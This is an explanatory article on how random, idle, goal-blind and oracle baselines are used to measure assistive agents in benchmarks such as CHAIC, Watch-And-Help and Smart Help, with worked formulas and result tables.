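# Random and solo baselines in the evaluation of assistive agents

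## What are random and solo baselines, and what does each measure?

An assistive agent is a program or robot built to help a partner with the partner's own task. Researchers test one by having it work with a partner and scoring the result. The partner would have got something done without help, so researchers compare the score with a reference point called a baseline. A solo baseline is the score when one agent does the task alone. A random baseline is the score with a helper that makes its choices at random. The two scores can be equal, but they measure different things.

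*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents a typical test of this kind, a set of simulated tasks called CHAIC. In the indoor tasks, a main agent (the partner whose task it is) has to find about ten objects in a house of six to eight rooms and carry them to a goal location. A second agent, the helper, does not know which objects the main agent wants and has to work that out by watching. The score is the percentage of the wanted objects that reach the goal location in time, whichever agent carried them.

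Suppose the main agent and the helper together deliver 65% of the objects. If the main agent alone delivers 40%, the helper added 25 percentage points. If the main agent alone delivers 65%, the helper added nothing, and if it delivers 75%, the helper lowered the score by 10 points. The team score is 65% in all three cases, so measuring the helper's effect requires a run without it. Counting the objects the helper carried is not enough, because the main agent might have fetched the same objects a minute later.

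### Why the partner is usually a program

That comparison requires the same partner to do the same task at least twice, once with the helper and once without. A person who has already searched the kitchen for forks will know where they are the second time, so benchmarks mostly use a simulated partner, a program that acts as the main agent. The program can repeat an episode from the same starting state as often as needed, and it keeps no memory between runs.

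The simulated partner in *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) keeps a belief about where objects are, searches through possible futures to choose its next subgoal, and works backwards from that subgoal to a list of actions. It replans at every step, so it reacts when the helper moves something. Puig and colleagues preferred this to a policy that imitates human demonstrations because they thought such a policy would not reliably finish complex tasks in a house the agent can only partly see. Human raters who judged how realistic the movements looked showed no significant preference between the program's movements and those of people.

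Other main agents are simpler. CHAIC's follows handwritten rules. It looks for a container first if more than half the time remains, and heads for the goal location with whatever it holds once less than a quarter remains. Du and colleagues concede that these rules make its behaviour less diverse than a person's. In *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the main agent has six ability settings, including how high it can reach and how much it can lift, and actions beyond its abilities fail.

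Baseline scores depend on the main agent used to measure them. A faster planner in that role raises the solo score and leaves less for any helper to add. The results can also be checked with people. In *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the *Watch-And-Help* study, ten human players took over the main agent's role, sometimes alone and sometimes with one of three helpers, and the helpers ranked in the same order as they had with the program.

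### The comparison conditions

A careful evaluation holds the main agent, its goal, the house, the starting positions and the time limit fixed, and changes only the helper.

In the solo baseline, the main agent works with no helper in the house. An idle helper is in the house but does nothing. Comparing the main agent's performance in these two conditions measures the effect of the helper's presence alone. Presence can matter because an idle robot can stand in a doorway, and a main agent that plans around a teammate may leave it work that never gets done. CHAIC and *Watch-And-Help* both run the main agent alone, but neither lists an idle helper among its baselines, although CHAIC's "wait" action would make one easy to run.

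A random-action helper chooses each low-level action, such as a step or a turn, at random. It has a body and moves around, but it has no skill. It is a very weak helper in a house with many rooms, because delivering a single plate takes a long sequence of correct steps that random choices almost never produce.

A random-plan helper, such as CHAIC's "random helper", picks a valid high-level plan at random from a list, and competent software carries it out. CHAIC's list includes plans such as exploring, following the main agent, going to a particular apple and picking it up, or taking whatever the helper holds to the goal location. The random helper uses the same software for seeing, remembering and route-finding as the study's language-model helper, so the two differ only in how they choose a plan.

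A results table can label both kinds "random". The random helper in *Smart Help* falls somewhere between them. It picks at random from 373 commands such as "pick up the bread", and a planner handles the walking, but commands that make no sense, such as opening an apple, still use up a turn.

A goal-blind helper works competently but does not use the partner's goal, and its behavior varies considerably with how it is built. CHAIC's rule-based helper follows nearly the same rules as the main agent but treats every available object as a possible target. The two studies by Puig and colleagues include a planner that pursues a goal drawn at random. A capable helper with the wrong goal can do more harm than a clumsy one. *Watch-And-Help* found the random-goal planner counterproductive, and the later paper by Puig and colleagues reports that a helper acting on a wrong goal typically does damage by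 undoing what the main agent has already finished.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tests a goal-blind helper that tries to increase its partner's empowerment, roughly the number of different future situations the partner can reach by its own actions. In the test, heavy blocks wall in a simulated person on a grid. With the person in the centre, this helper freed the person to reach the goal in every trial. A helper that tried to infer the goal, with every square as a candidate, succeeded in only 50% of trials because it sometimes pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clue. When the helper had only two candidate goals, one of them correct, inference also succeeded every time, and faster (2.57 steps on average against 4.8). Since a goal-blind helper can perform well, a helper that is said to understand its partner should have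 to beat a good goal-blind one.

The oracle helper, which has the true goal and other hidden information, gives an estimate of the best reachable score, though a better planner with the same information could still beat it. CHAIC's oracle follows the same rules as the goal-blind helper but has both the true goal and perfect recognition of objects, so the gap between their scores reflects both advantages. *Watch-And-Help* separates these better, with one helper that knows the goal but sees only part of the house and another that knows the goal and the whole house. It also has a version in which the main agent knows the whole house, but because this changes the helper's partner, it cannot serve as an upper limit on what the helper alone could add.

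### Gain over solo and share of headroom

Write V(x) for the average score of the main agent working with helper x, and V(none) for the solo baseline. Two quantities follow.

Gain over solo = V(helper) − V(none)

Share of headroom closed = (V(helper) − V(none)) / (V(oracle) − V(none))

The denominator of the second fraction is the headroom, which is the oracle's score minus the solo baseline. It is the most that a helper could measurably add. The numbers below are invented, and each score is the percentage of objects delivered.

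| Condition | Score | Gain over solo | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Idle helper | 48 | −2 | −7% |
| Random-action helper | 46 | −4 | −13% |
| Random-plan helper | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Goal-blind helper | 62 | 12 | 40% |
| Helper under test | 65 | 15 | 50% |
| Oracle helper | 80 | 30 | 100% |

The helper under test gains 15 points and closes half the headroom. The goal-blind helper gains 12, which leaves only 3 points to attribute to what the tested helper learned about its partner's wishes. The random-plan helper scores 2 points more than the idle helper because it occasionally makes useful deliveries. These roughly offset the effect of the space it takes up, so its score matches the solo score.

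The share is sensitive to small errors when the headroom is small. Suppose the main agent scores 76 alone and the oracle scores 80. A gain of 2 points is then half the headroom, and a one-point error in the helper's average changes the share by 25 percentage points. If the oracle does no better than the main agent alone, the share is meaningless.

Published papers often use related measures. Both studies by Puig and colleagues report speedup, the number of steps the main agent needs alone divided by the number it needs with the helper, minus one. A main agent that takes 100 steps alone and 50 with help has a speedup of 1. The oracle in *NOPA* reached 1.29, so the main agent took about 2.3 times as many steps alone as with the oracle's help. CHAIC reports an "efficiency improvement", which divides the gain by the solo score or the team score, whichever is larger, to keep the ratio stable when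 the solo score is tiny. The tested helper in the table gains 15 points, so its efficiency improvement is 15/65, or 23%. Dividing the same gain by the solo score would give 30%, and dividing it by the headroom gives 50%.

### Where the random baseline comes from

Random baselines came into reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, as a way to interpret scores. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tested learning agents on 55 Atari games that are scored on different scales. A random player scored 288 in *Asterix* and −1 in *Boxing*, for example. They compared the agents with players that pressed buttons at random, held one button throughout, or held one button 95% of the time, to show whether the agents had learned anything. The learning agents beat these players in 40 of the 55 games.

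Their first attempt at a common scale, dividing by the random player's score, went wrong where that score was close to zero: in *Freeway*, ordinary results of 10 to 20 points turned into thousands. A range with a low and a high reference works better. For the 2015 paper on DeepMind's DQN agent, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, describe a scale on which random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100%:

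100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

*Atari-5* (2022) lists *Breakout* scores of 1.72 points for random play and 30.5 for a human, so an agent that scores 16.1 points is about 50% of the way from the random score to the human score. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the 2015 reference scores as fixed constants and does not measure them again.

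The share of headroom has the same form as a score normalized against random play, but its zero is the solo score. Random play is a natural zero in *Breakout* because nobody plays if the agent does not. In an assistance task, the main agent works whether or not anyone helps, so the natural zero is its score without help, and a random helper can bring the score below that. Bellemare and colleagues found a similar effect in the Atari games *Tennis*, *Double Dunk* and *Journey Escape*, where doing nothing scored best because an agent that refuses to play loses no points.

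### Two ways to match a random agent

"Random does as well as solo" can describe two nearly opposite situations.

Suppose the main agent in the invented house delivers 50% of the objects both alone and with a random-plan helper. The solo score shows that one agent can do at least part of the task. The equal scores mean that the random helper's contributions and interference either cancel out or are both negligible. Several CHAIC tasks come close to this pattern.

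If the task is to carry a sofa that takes two to lift, a competent agent alone scores 0, and so does an agent that acts at random. The scores match because of the task, and would match however skilled the competent agent was, so they are not evidence about random helpers. A run with an oracle helper, which might score 90, shows that two agents can do the task. The raw team score equals the gain over solo only when the solo score is 0, as it is here.

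*Smart Help* is close to the sofa case by design. Cao and colleagues left out seven combinations of task and ability that the main agent could have completed alone and tested on the remaining fourteen. The pair completed the task in 7.4% of runs with the random helper, 4.3% with a planner that followed a random goal, and 59.3% with a planner that was given the true goal. Since the main agent could not complete these tasks alone, a helper could not lower its success rate, and the two low figures are not evidence that random help is harmless.

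The result also depends on whether the score counts whole tasks or separate subgoals. With the same random helper, the pair still completed 36.4% of the subgoals. The helper stepped in on only 5.7% of the occasions when the main agent needed it, so the main agent presumably did most of this work itself. The main agent appears unable to complete whole tasks alone but able to complete some subgoals, so a bad helper could lower its subgoal score.

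## Why can a random helper score the same as no helper?

A random helper can match the solo baseline if it prevents about as many of its partner's deliveries as it makes itself. Du and colleagues found that a random helper scored close to the solo baseline in six of CHAIC's eight tasks. In the other two, it raised the score substantially.

### Partners and tasks in CHAIC

The main agents in CHAIC differ in the range of heights they can reach and the maximum weight they can lift. An action beyond one of these limits can still succeed, with probability exp(−δ/α)/β, where δ is how far the action exceeds the limit and α and β are constants. If an object is both too high and too heavy, the two probabilities are multiplied.

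One main agent has no constraints. The child agent is 1.2 metres tall and can reach up to 1.5 metres. The wheelchair user can reach objects between 0.25 and 1.5 metres from the floor, and a couch can block its way. Another main agent walks slowly with a bicycle and a child who may run away, and it has to park the bicycle before picking anything up. The frail agent has a strength limit of 100, compared with the helper's 600.

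Six of the tasks take place indoors. The agent with no constraints does one. The wheelchair user does two, one with the wanted objects on the floor and one with obstacles between most of the rooms. The child does three, in which the wanted objects, the containers or the goal location is high up. Outdoors, the agent with the bicycle collects 11 to 13 items from shops along a road, and the frail agent moves five pieces of furniture to a truck about 10 metres away.

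An agent can hold two things at once. One of them can be a container with three objects in it, so a well-organised agent carries four objects per trip. Each task has 12 test episodes. An episode ends when all the wanted objects are at the goal location or when time runs out, after 1,500 frames in the furniture task and 3,000 in the others.

The random helper draws its plans from a list, which in one example from the shopping task has about 14 entries. Most are plans to fetch a particular item, and only one is a plan to deliver whatever the helper is holding to the goal location. To be useful, the helper has to pick up a wanted item and then draw the delivery plan before time runs out.

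The table gives the average percentage of wanted objects that reached the goal location.

| Task | Main agent | Alone | With random helper | With oracle helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Unconstrained | 53 | 52 | 77 |
| Low target | Wheelchair user | 51 | 50 | 82 |
| High target | Child | 30 | 27 | 49 |
| High container | Child | 37 | 36 | 69 |
| High goal location | Child | 28 | 33 | 61 |
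| Shopping | With bicycle | 37 | 39 | 61 |
| Obstacle | Wheelchair user | 7 | 21 | 60 |
| Moving house | Frail agent | 17 | 48 | 76 |

In the first six tasks, the random helper changed the score by between −3 and +5 percentage points. The averages have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so these differences may be due to chance. The oracle scored 19 to 33 points above the main agent alone, so good help could have raised the score in all six tasks.

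### Who made the deliveries

A team's total can stay the same while the division of work changes. Du and colleagues report each helper's completion ratio, the share of the pair's completed work that the helper did. Multiplying this ratio by the transport rate gives a rough figure for the helper's deliveries, and the main agent made the rest.

In the task with no constraint, the main agent delivered 53% of the wanted objects when it worked alone. With a random helper, the pair's transport rate was 52%. The helper made 9% of those deliveries, so it delivered about 5% of the wanted objects and the main agent delivered about 47%. The helper's 5 points nearly offset the roughly 6 points the main agent lost.

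The same calculation for every task gives the following figures, in percentage points.

| Task | Random helper's deliveries | Change in main agent's deliveries | Oracle's deliveries | Change in main agent's deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5 | −6 | 39 | −15 |
| Low target | 5 | −6 | 48 | −17 |
| High target | 3 | −6 | 31 | −12 |
| High container | 4 | −5 | 46 | −14 |
| High goal location | 2 | +3 | 45 | −12 |
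| Shopping | 3 | −1 | 27 | −3 |
| Obstacle | 2 | +12 | 23 | +30 |
| Moving house | 35 | −4 | 59 | 0 |

These figures are products of rounded averages, which generally differ from the average of the products calculated for each episode. The difference can be large. In the obstacle task, dividing the random helper's average gain by the average team score gives an efficiency improvement of 67%, but the paper reports 56%, presumably because it averages the ratio over episodes. The paper also does not explain how furniture carried by both agents counts toward the completion ratio.

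Even so, the random helper delivered very little in most tasks. With about ten wanted objects in a house, 5 points is half an object per episode, or about six objects over the 12 test episodes. In the task with no constraint, the main agent wanted only 24% of the objects that the random helper delivered, so the helper probably took about two objects to the goal location in each episode. The percentage of delivered objects that the main agent wanted ranged from 14% to 34% across the seven tasks for which the paper reports it.

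The main agent's losses could come from redundancy or interference. A helper's delivery is redundant if the main agent would have made it anyway. Interference is anything the helper does that makes the main agent less productive, such as blocking its path.

For each delivery the helper makes, the main agent can lose at most one to redundancy. Redundancy therefore cannot fully explain a loss of 6 points beside a helper that delivers 5, although the extra point could easily be chance. The oracle gives a more realistic estimate because it spends its time fetching the right objects, so much of the main agent's loss beside it is probably redundancy. In the five indoor tasks without obstacles, the main agent lost between 0.26 and 0.39 deliveries for each one the oracle made. At that rate, redundancy would explain about 2 of the 6 points the main agent lost beside the random helper in the task with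 no constraint. Interference or chance would have to explain the other 4.

The high goal location task is evidence for chance as an explanation. The main agent delivered 3 points more with the random helper than alone, and nothing in the task seems to explain why a random helper would make the agent more productive.

If the random helper did interfere with the main agent, one likely way was by blocking it. Du and colleagues noticed that a different helper, which used a vision-language model, sometimes blocked the main agent by following it too often, and following is also one of the random helper's plans. The random helper may also have taken containers that the main agent needed. A house has at most six containers, and each disappears once an agent takes it to the goal location. Because the main agent looks for a container early on, a helper that takes one away could slow it down and reduce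 how much it can carry. Du and colleagues did not test either explanation for the random helper.

### A simple model of the change in score

The change from the solo baseline has three parts:

Change = useful deliveries × (1 − redundant share) − partner's loss from interference

A helper's useful deliveries are the wanted objects it delivers, and the redundant share is the fraction of these that the partner would have delivered anyway. Estimating this share requires a counterfactual without the helper. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a framework for evaluating robots that help without waiting for a command, defines this counterfactual as the sequence of events when the person acts alone under the same dynamics. In a simulator, researchers can replay the episode without the helper and record which objects the partner delivers.

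When a helper delivers an object that its partner would have fetched, the partner may use the time saved to fetch another. The helper's delivery then still raises the total, so the redundant share should include only deliveries after which the partner does not fetch another object instead.

Suppose a partner delivers 5 objects alone. A random helper delivers 0.5 objects on average, and a fifth of them are redundant, so its deliveries add 0.4 to the total. If the partner's deliveries are proportional to its working time, losing 8% of that time reduces its deliveries by 0.4 and cancels the help. In an episode of 3,000 frames, that is 240 frames, which the partner could lose by waiting at a few doorways or searching longer for a basket. These numbers are invented, but they are realistic in size for CHAIC. In the task with no constraint, the main agent loses 6 points out of 53, or about 11%.

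The slowdown at which help and interference cancel is:

Break-even slowdown = useful deliveries × (1 − redundant share) / partner's solo deliveries

A competent helper that delivers 4 objects, with the same share of them redundant, would have to slow its partner by 64% to cancel out the benefit of its help. Interference that hardly affects a good helper's score can therefore determine whether a random helper scores above or below the solo baseline.

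The formula also implies that random help should look better with a weaker partner. If the partner delivers only 2 objects alone, the break-even slowdown rises from 8% to 20%. CHAIC's results with the child do not clearly show this. The child delivered about 30% of the objects alone in both the high target and high goal location tasks, but the random helper lowered the score by 3 points in one task and raised it by 5 in the other.

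Treating losses as proportional to time is a simplification, because CHAIC's agents deliver objects in batches. A main agent that arrives a few frames late with a full load can lose four deliveries at once, while an equally long delay at the start of the episode might not lose any. A random helper could therefore match the solo baseline on average while raising the score in some episodes and seriously reducing it in others.

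### Conditions that produce a match

In most CHAIC tasks, each object is a separate job that one agent can finish. The main agent can therefore make progress without help, and a helper that fetches the wrong object does not spoil the deliveries the main agent has already made. The example list of plans includes no plan for removing objects from the goal location, so the random helper probably cannot undo finished work. This may be why it did less harm than the counterproductive random-goal planner in *Watch-And-Help*.

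How much a helper interferes depends heavily on the layout. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) tested trained agents in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. It paired each agent with unfamiliar partners and compared its score with that of an agent trained for that partner. In a layout with largely separate workspaces, an agent trained with a method called MEP reached 61% of this reference score. In a layout with narrow passages around a long table, where players often block each other, it reached 2%. Blocking is unlikely to be the only cause, because the layouts also differ in how players pass ingredients to each other. But the difference suggests that a random helper could match the solo score in a spacious kitchen and fall well below it in a cramped one.

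A random helper can score the same as no helper if the main agent does not rely on it. CHAIC's main agent goes to the nearest target object whatever the helper is doing. It never leaves an object for the helper to collect, so a useless helper can slow it down but cannot leave it with half the work undone. A main agent that divided the house with the helper would do much worse than CHAIC's if the helper acted at random.

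*Assistance Without Interruption* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a partner that depends even less on the helper. In its benchmark, NIABench, a simulated person follows a fixed script and the robot is not allowed to interrupt. The main score is the number of steps the person takes alone minus the number they take with the robot's help. The paper does not test a random helper, but one would probably score close to zero, because most of its actions would save no steps and it could not slow the person down by interrupting. The robot's mistakes could still lower the separate success rate. GPT-4 without special prompting saved an average of 9.9 steps, and 83.1% of its tasks ended successfully. The paper's own method saved 29.4 steps, with a success rate of 95%.

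**Rare useful actions.** A helper can also match the solo score because it has almost no effect. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports how much faster a main agent finishes with each helper than alone. In a grid world where the main agent has to bring together two blocks of particular colours, a helper pursuing a random goal produced a speedup of 0.0%. Helpers that used GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash to guess the goal also scored 0.0%, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and failed to pick up a block before the task ended. The paper does not explain the random-goal helper's score, but the same problem could have caused it. The best trained helper reached 24.5%, so the task did leave room for help.

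In the same study's household tasks, the random-goal helper slowed the main agent slightly, with a speedup of −2.2%. The best trained helper produced a speedup of 19.1%.

A random helper can score the same as no helper if the time limit is very short or very long. With too little time, a random helper rarely completes a delivery. With too much time, the partner can deliver everything alone, so the helper's deliveries are redundant. Suppose the partner in the invented example needs 600 frames per object and there are 10 objects to deliver. At 300 frames, neither agent is likely to have delivered anything. At 3,000 frames, the partner has delivered 5 objects and a helper can still add to the total. At 6,000 frames, the partner has delivered all 10 and no helper can raise the score, although a good one would make the pair finish sooner.

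**The score may already be at its floor or ceiling.** If the partner already delivers everything, no helper can raise the percentage delivered. A partner may also be so unproductive that no helper can raise the score above zero. In three of the five Overcooked layouts that Wang, Chuang and their co-authors used, one of the ten test partners scored zero even with an agent trained specifically to work with it. They exclude such partners from their comparison with the reference score because it would require dividing by zero. Leaving them in an average of raw scores would make good and bad helpers look more alike.

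### When random help raises the score

A random helper has few ways to go wrong in CHAIC's furniture task. The main agent wants all five pieces, so the helper cannot choose the wrong one, and the truck is only about 10 metres away. The helper is also much stronger than the frail main agent. The furniture weighs between 50 and 900. If the weights were spread evenly over that range, the helper could lift about 65% of the pieces within its limit, and the main agent about 6%. The two can also lift a piece together.

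Alone, the frail agent moved an average of 0.85 pieces. With the random helper, the pair moved 2.4, and the helper moved about 1.75 of those. The frail agent's own deliveries fell by about 0.2 pieces, much less than the helper added. With the oracle, the pair moved 3.8. The random helper therefore closed just over half the gap between the solo and oracle scores without understanding its partner, mainly because the task needed another strong agent.

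In the obstacle task, by contrast, the gain came mostly from the wheelchair user, whose deliveries rose from 7% to about 19% of the wanted objects. The random helper delivered only about 2% itself. In the model, the loss from interference is negative here because the helper's presence made its partner more productive.

The most likely explanation is that the random helper sometimes moved an obstacle out of the way. Du and colleagues say that clearing obstacles first is a reasonable strategy for this task, but they do not report how many the random helper moved. The oracle's results fit this explanation, since the wheelchair user delivered about 30 points more with the oracle than alone. A few lucky actions can matter much more in this task than in the others, because clearing a doorway once can help the partner for the rest of the episode, while delivering an apple adds only one apple to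 the score.

The low solo scores in both tasks also limit the damage a random helper can do. A main agent that delivers 7% alone can lose at most 7 points, while one that delivers 53% can lose up to 53.

### The effect of the scoring rule

CHAIC does not deduct points when a helper delivers the wrong object. The random helper's useless deliveries therefore lower the score only if they get in the main agent's way or use up something it needs, such as a container.

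Other benchmarks do penalise such mistakes. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Strangers to Assistants*, built a simulated home in which a helper has to work out what a user wants from indirect hints. If the user has N goals, the helper earns 1/N for each goal it completes and loses 1/(2N) for each wrong one. A helper therefore has to be right more than a third of the time to score above zero. In the tasks where the CHAIC paper reports this percentage, its random helper was right between 14% and 34% of the time, so it would gain almost nothing or lose points in each of them.

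If the rule were applied to CHAIC's task with no constraint, which has ten wanted objects, each wrong delivery would lower the score by 5 points. The random helper made about 1.5 wrong deliveries per episode, so the total penalty would be about 7 points. The pair would then score about 8 points below the main agent alone instead of 1 point below, even though the helper's behaviour had not changed.

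A score based only on finished work also leaves out the partner's effort. *Robots That Take Initiative* subtracts a penalty for the person's actions from the value of the goals achieved, so a robot can help by making the same result less tiring to reach. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a study of assistants that help a simulated person build structures, measures how much is built and how many actions the person takes, and compares both with the person building alone. Its best assistants increased the amount built and reduced the person's actions. If the study reported only the amount built, an assistant that reduced the person's actions without increasing that amount would look no better than no assistant.

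In CHAIC's shopping task, the child can run away while the main agent is shopping, which the transport rate does not measure. The child was away from the main agent in 32% of frames with the random helper and 17% with the oracle. Du and colleagues give no figure for the main agent alone, so it is unclear whether the random helper, which raised the transport rate by only 2 points, made the child easier or harder to look after.

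## What does it mean when a trained assistant does no better than random?

If a trained assistant only matches a random helper, its training has produced no visible benefit on that score. The assistant may have learned nothing, or it may have learned something useful that its own mistakes cancel out or that the score does not measure. Several assistants published in 2024 tied with a random helper or did worse, and other results from the same studies help narrow down the cause.

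### Training an assistant to increase a partner's influence

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants without telling them what their partner wanted. Like the earlier AvE method, theirs aims to increase the partner's empowerment, which here means how strongly the partner's actions affect what happens later. They define it as:

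Effective empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜ is the partner's action at step t, sₜ is the current state, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the action improves a prediction of that later state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. "Effective" means the calculation uses the partner's actual behaviour, not the most influential behaviour possible.

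Suppose a person stands on a grid with blocks on all four sides and tries each direction equally often. The person never moves, so the action has no effect on the next state and the mutual information between them is 0 bits. An assistant that removes blocks helps the person without knowing where they want to go. Removing one block raises the mutual information to 0.81 bits, and removing all four raises it to 2 bits because each move then leads to a different square.

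During training, the new assistant learns two predictions of the future, one that uses the partner's current action and one that ignores it. It earns a high reward when the first prediction fits what happens later much better than the second.

Myers and colleagues also prove that greater effective empowerment raises a lower bound on the partner's average reward. The proof assumes that the partner's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that the partner can eventually reach any state, and that γ is close enough to 1. Because the bound applies to an average over many goals, it gives no guarantee for a partner with one particular goal, such as making soup. The objective can even conflict with what someone wants, as in their example of a family that has a child and so has fewer choices of holiday. Comparing the assistant with a random helper tests whether the objective works for a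 particular partner and task.

### Results in a grid world and a kitchen game

The first test extends the grid world from the AvE study, in which the assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. The original had two blocks, and Myers and colleagues added versions with five, seven and ten. They averaged the results over 20 training runs. With two blocks, AvE and the new method reached a similar reward, although the new method learned more slowly. On the harder versions, the new method scored much higher than AvE, which did worse than a random helper.

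AvE estimates empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final positions vary. Myers and colleagues argue that this method does not scale to complex environments. They do not examine why AvE did worse than random rather than matching it.

The second test uses the cooking game Overcooked, with a partner model that imitates recorded human play. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. The table gives the average scores. The "reward inference" assistant estimates its partner's goal and then works towards it.

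| Layout | Random helper | AvE | Reward inference | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 59.36 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 72.00 ± 5.37 |
| Coordination ring | 6.02 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 8.40 ± 0.69 |
| Cramped room | 69.26 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 91.33 ± 4.08 |

The new method has the highest average score in every layout. Reward inference scores almost the same as the random helper in two layouts and 30 points below it in the cramped room. Myers and colleagues describe AvE as no better than random, which fits the coordination ring but understates how poorly AvE did in the cramped room, where it scored 93% less than the random helper.

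The paper gives no error figures for the random scores, so it is unclear how much they would change if the experiment were run again. It also does not define the ± figures in this table. If they are standard errors, and the random helper's average is as uncertain as the new method's, the new method leads by about 1.7 standard errors in the asymmetric layout, 2.4 in the ring and 3.8 in the cramped room. On those assumptions, the lead in the asymmetric layout could easily be chance, and the lead in the cramped room is probably real.

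The table also has no score for the partner alone, so we can't tell from it whether any of these assistants helped. If the partner would score 50 alone in the cramped room, the random helper added 19 points and the new method added 41. If the partner would score 69 alone, the random helper made no difference. If the partner would score 95 alone, both lowered the score, the random helper by 26 points and the new method by 4.

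A baseline with an idle helper would be a useful addition in a small kitchen, where the assistant may mostly need to stay out of the way. It would also address a possible problem with the solo baseline. If the partner model learned from two-player games, it might wait for a teammate who is not there, and its low solo score would then have little to do with needing help.

### Learned helpers in CHAIC

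CHAIC includes a solo baseline, and several of its helpers scored below it. Du and colleagues tested a helper trained by reinforcement learning, a version of the Smart Help model, and a helper that used GPT-4o to choose plans based on images and text. The table shows the percentage of wanted objects delivered.

| Task | Alone | Random | Reinforcement learning | Smart Help model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
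| No constraint | 53 | 52 | 45 | 46 | 63 |
| Low target | 51 | 50 | 43 | 49 | 69 |
| High target | 30 | 27 | 26 | 24 | 33 |
| High container | 37 | 36 | 28 | 26 | 43 |
| High goal location | 28 | 33 | 25 | 31 | 26 |
| Shopping | 37 | 39 | 32 | 32 | 50 |
| Obstacle | 7 | 21 | 11 | 13 | 40 |
| Moving house | 17 | 48 | 67 | 57 | 70 |

The scores for the two learned helpers come from a separate set of results, in which three of the solo scores differ by one point from those shown here.

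Du and colleagues say that the learned helpers performed similarly to no helper in most tasks, but the averages look somewhat worse. The reinforcement-learning helper scored below the main agent alone in six of the eight tasks, by 2 to 10 points, and the Smart Help model did so in five. Both scored below the random helper in every task except moving house, where a second strong agent is useful almost whatever it does. The paper gives no standard errors for the learned helpers, so some of the individual gaps may be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for both helpers scoring below random in seven of the eight tasks.

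The GPT-4o helper beat both baselines in seven tasks. The exception was the high goal location task, where the score was 26% with the GPT-4o helper, 28% for the main agent alone and 33% with the random helper. These averages are too close to rank, since their standard errors are 4 to 5 points. Du and colleagues ran their main experiments in May and June 2024, so the result applies to the GPT-4o of that time and is weak evidence about current models.

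### Nothing learned

The reinforcement-learning helper may have had too little training. Du and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps on each task, which took a day on one graphics processor because the simulator is slow and cannot run copies in parallel. If each step is an action lasting ten frames, 10,000 steps cover only about 33 full episodes. Du and colleagues also attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from images.

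CHAIC's random helper is a poor control for testing this explanation, because it picks plans at random but competent software carries them out. The reinforcement-learning helper was trained end to end, so it apparently had to learn to turn images into actions. A better control would be the same network before training, or a helper that chooses randomly from the same set of actions. A trained helper that beats these controls but does worse than a random-plan helper has learned something, though less than the planning software already provides.

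The training reward can also reveal learning that the task score misses. In the *Smart Help* study, Cao and colleagues trained one helper to choose commands directly from what it observed. It earned 20 points for completing one of the main agent's goals but lost 30 if the main agent could have managed that goal alone. The main agent and this helper completed 6.7% of tasks together, compared with 7.4% when the helper acted randomly. The test covered 10 rooms, 14 combinations of task and ability, and three repeats, which gives about 28 and 31 successes in 420 runs. Both helpers stepped in on 5.7% of the occasions when the main agent needed help.

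The trained helper still earned a better average reward, −26.2 against −31.3. If both figures use the same reward formula, training changed its behaviour, teaching it to avoid penalties but not to help. It may have issued fewer nonsensical commands, which carry a penalty of 0.5 points each instead of the usual 0.12, or taken over fewer goals that the main agent could handle.

The same kind of helper trained without the 30-point penalty completed 26.7% of tasks, so the penalty is a likely cause of the tie. Cao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a different model, which completed 18.1% of tasks when they applied the penalty from the start and 48.3% when they first trained it without the penalty and added it later. An assistant that loses points for unnecessary help before it has learned how to help may learn to do very little.

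### Help cancelled by harm

An assistant may do useful work and slow its partner down by a similar amount. To detect this, researchers need to count each agent's deliveries separately and compare the partner's count with its solo result.

The GPT-4o helper's result in the high goal location task may be an example. The helper made 18% of the pair's deliveries, or about 5% of the wanted objects. The main agent delivered about 21% of the wanted objects, down from 28% when it worked alone. The helper therefore added about 5 percentage points while the main agent's share fell by about 7, although differences of this size could be chance.

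Du and colleagues explain the result by what they saw the helper do. When it could not work out which objects its partner wanted, it kept following the partner, delivered nothing and sometimes blocked the way. The average of 5% suggests that it did this in some episodes and made deliveries in others. The efficiency improvement, which averages the changes in individual episodes, also suggests that results varied. It was −20%, although the average score fell by only 2 points out of 28, or 7%. A few episodes in which the pair did much worse than the main agent alone would produce this difference.

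Researchers could test the blocking explanation by letting the partner walk through the helper. If the partner's deliveries recover, the helper was in the way. If they do not, the helper may be taking containers or fetching objects that the partner would have delivered anyway. Counting the frames in which the partner is stuck would be easier, but it would miss the time the partner loses by taking a longer route.

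### A correct goal and poor execution

An assistant can predict its partner's goal correctly and still choose actions too poorly to help. The Smart Help model in CHAIC seems to be an example. Its goal predictor was 93% accurate, but the part that chose actions was trained for 10,000 steps, the same number as the reinforcement-learning helper.

The 93% figure, however, is weak evidence that the model understood the main agent's whole goal. The predictor identified only what the main agent was doing at that moment, and recognising that someone is picking up an apple does not reveal the other nine or so objects on their list. The predictor could also answer "unknown", which was the correct label whenever the main agent had been out of sight throughout the observation period. The model may have had both an incomplete idea of the goal and poor control of its actions.

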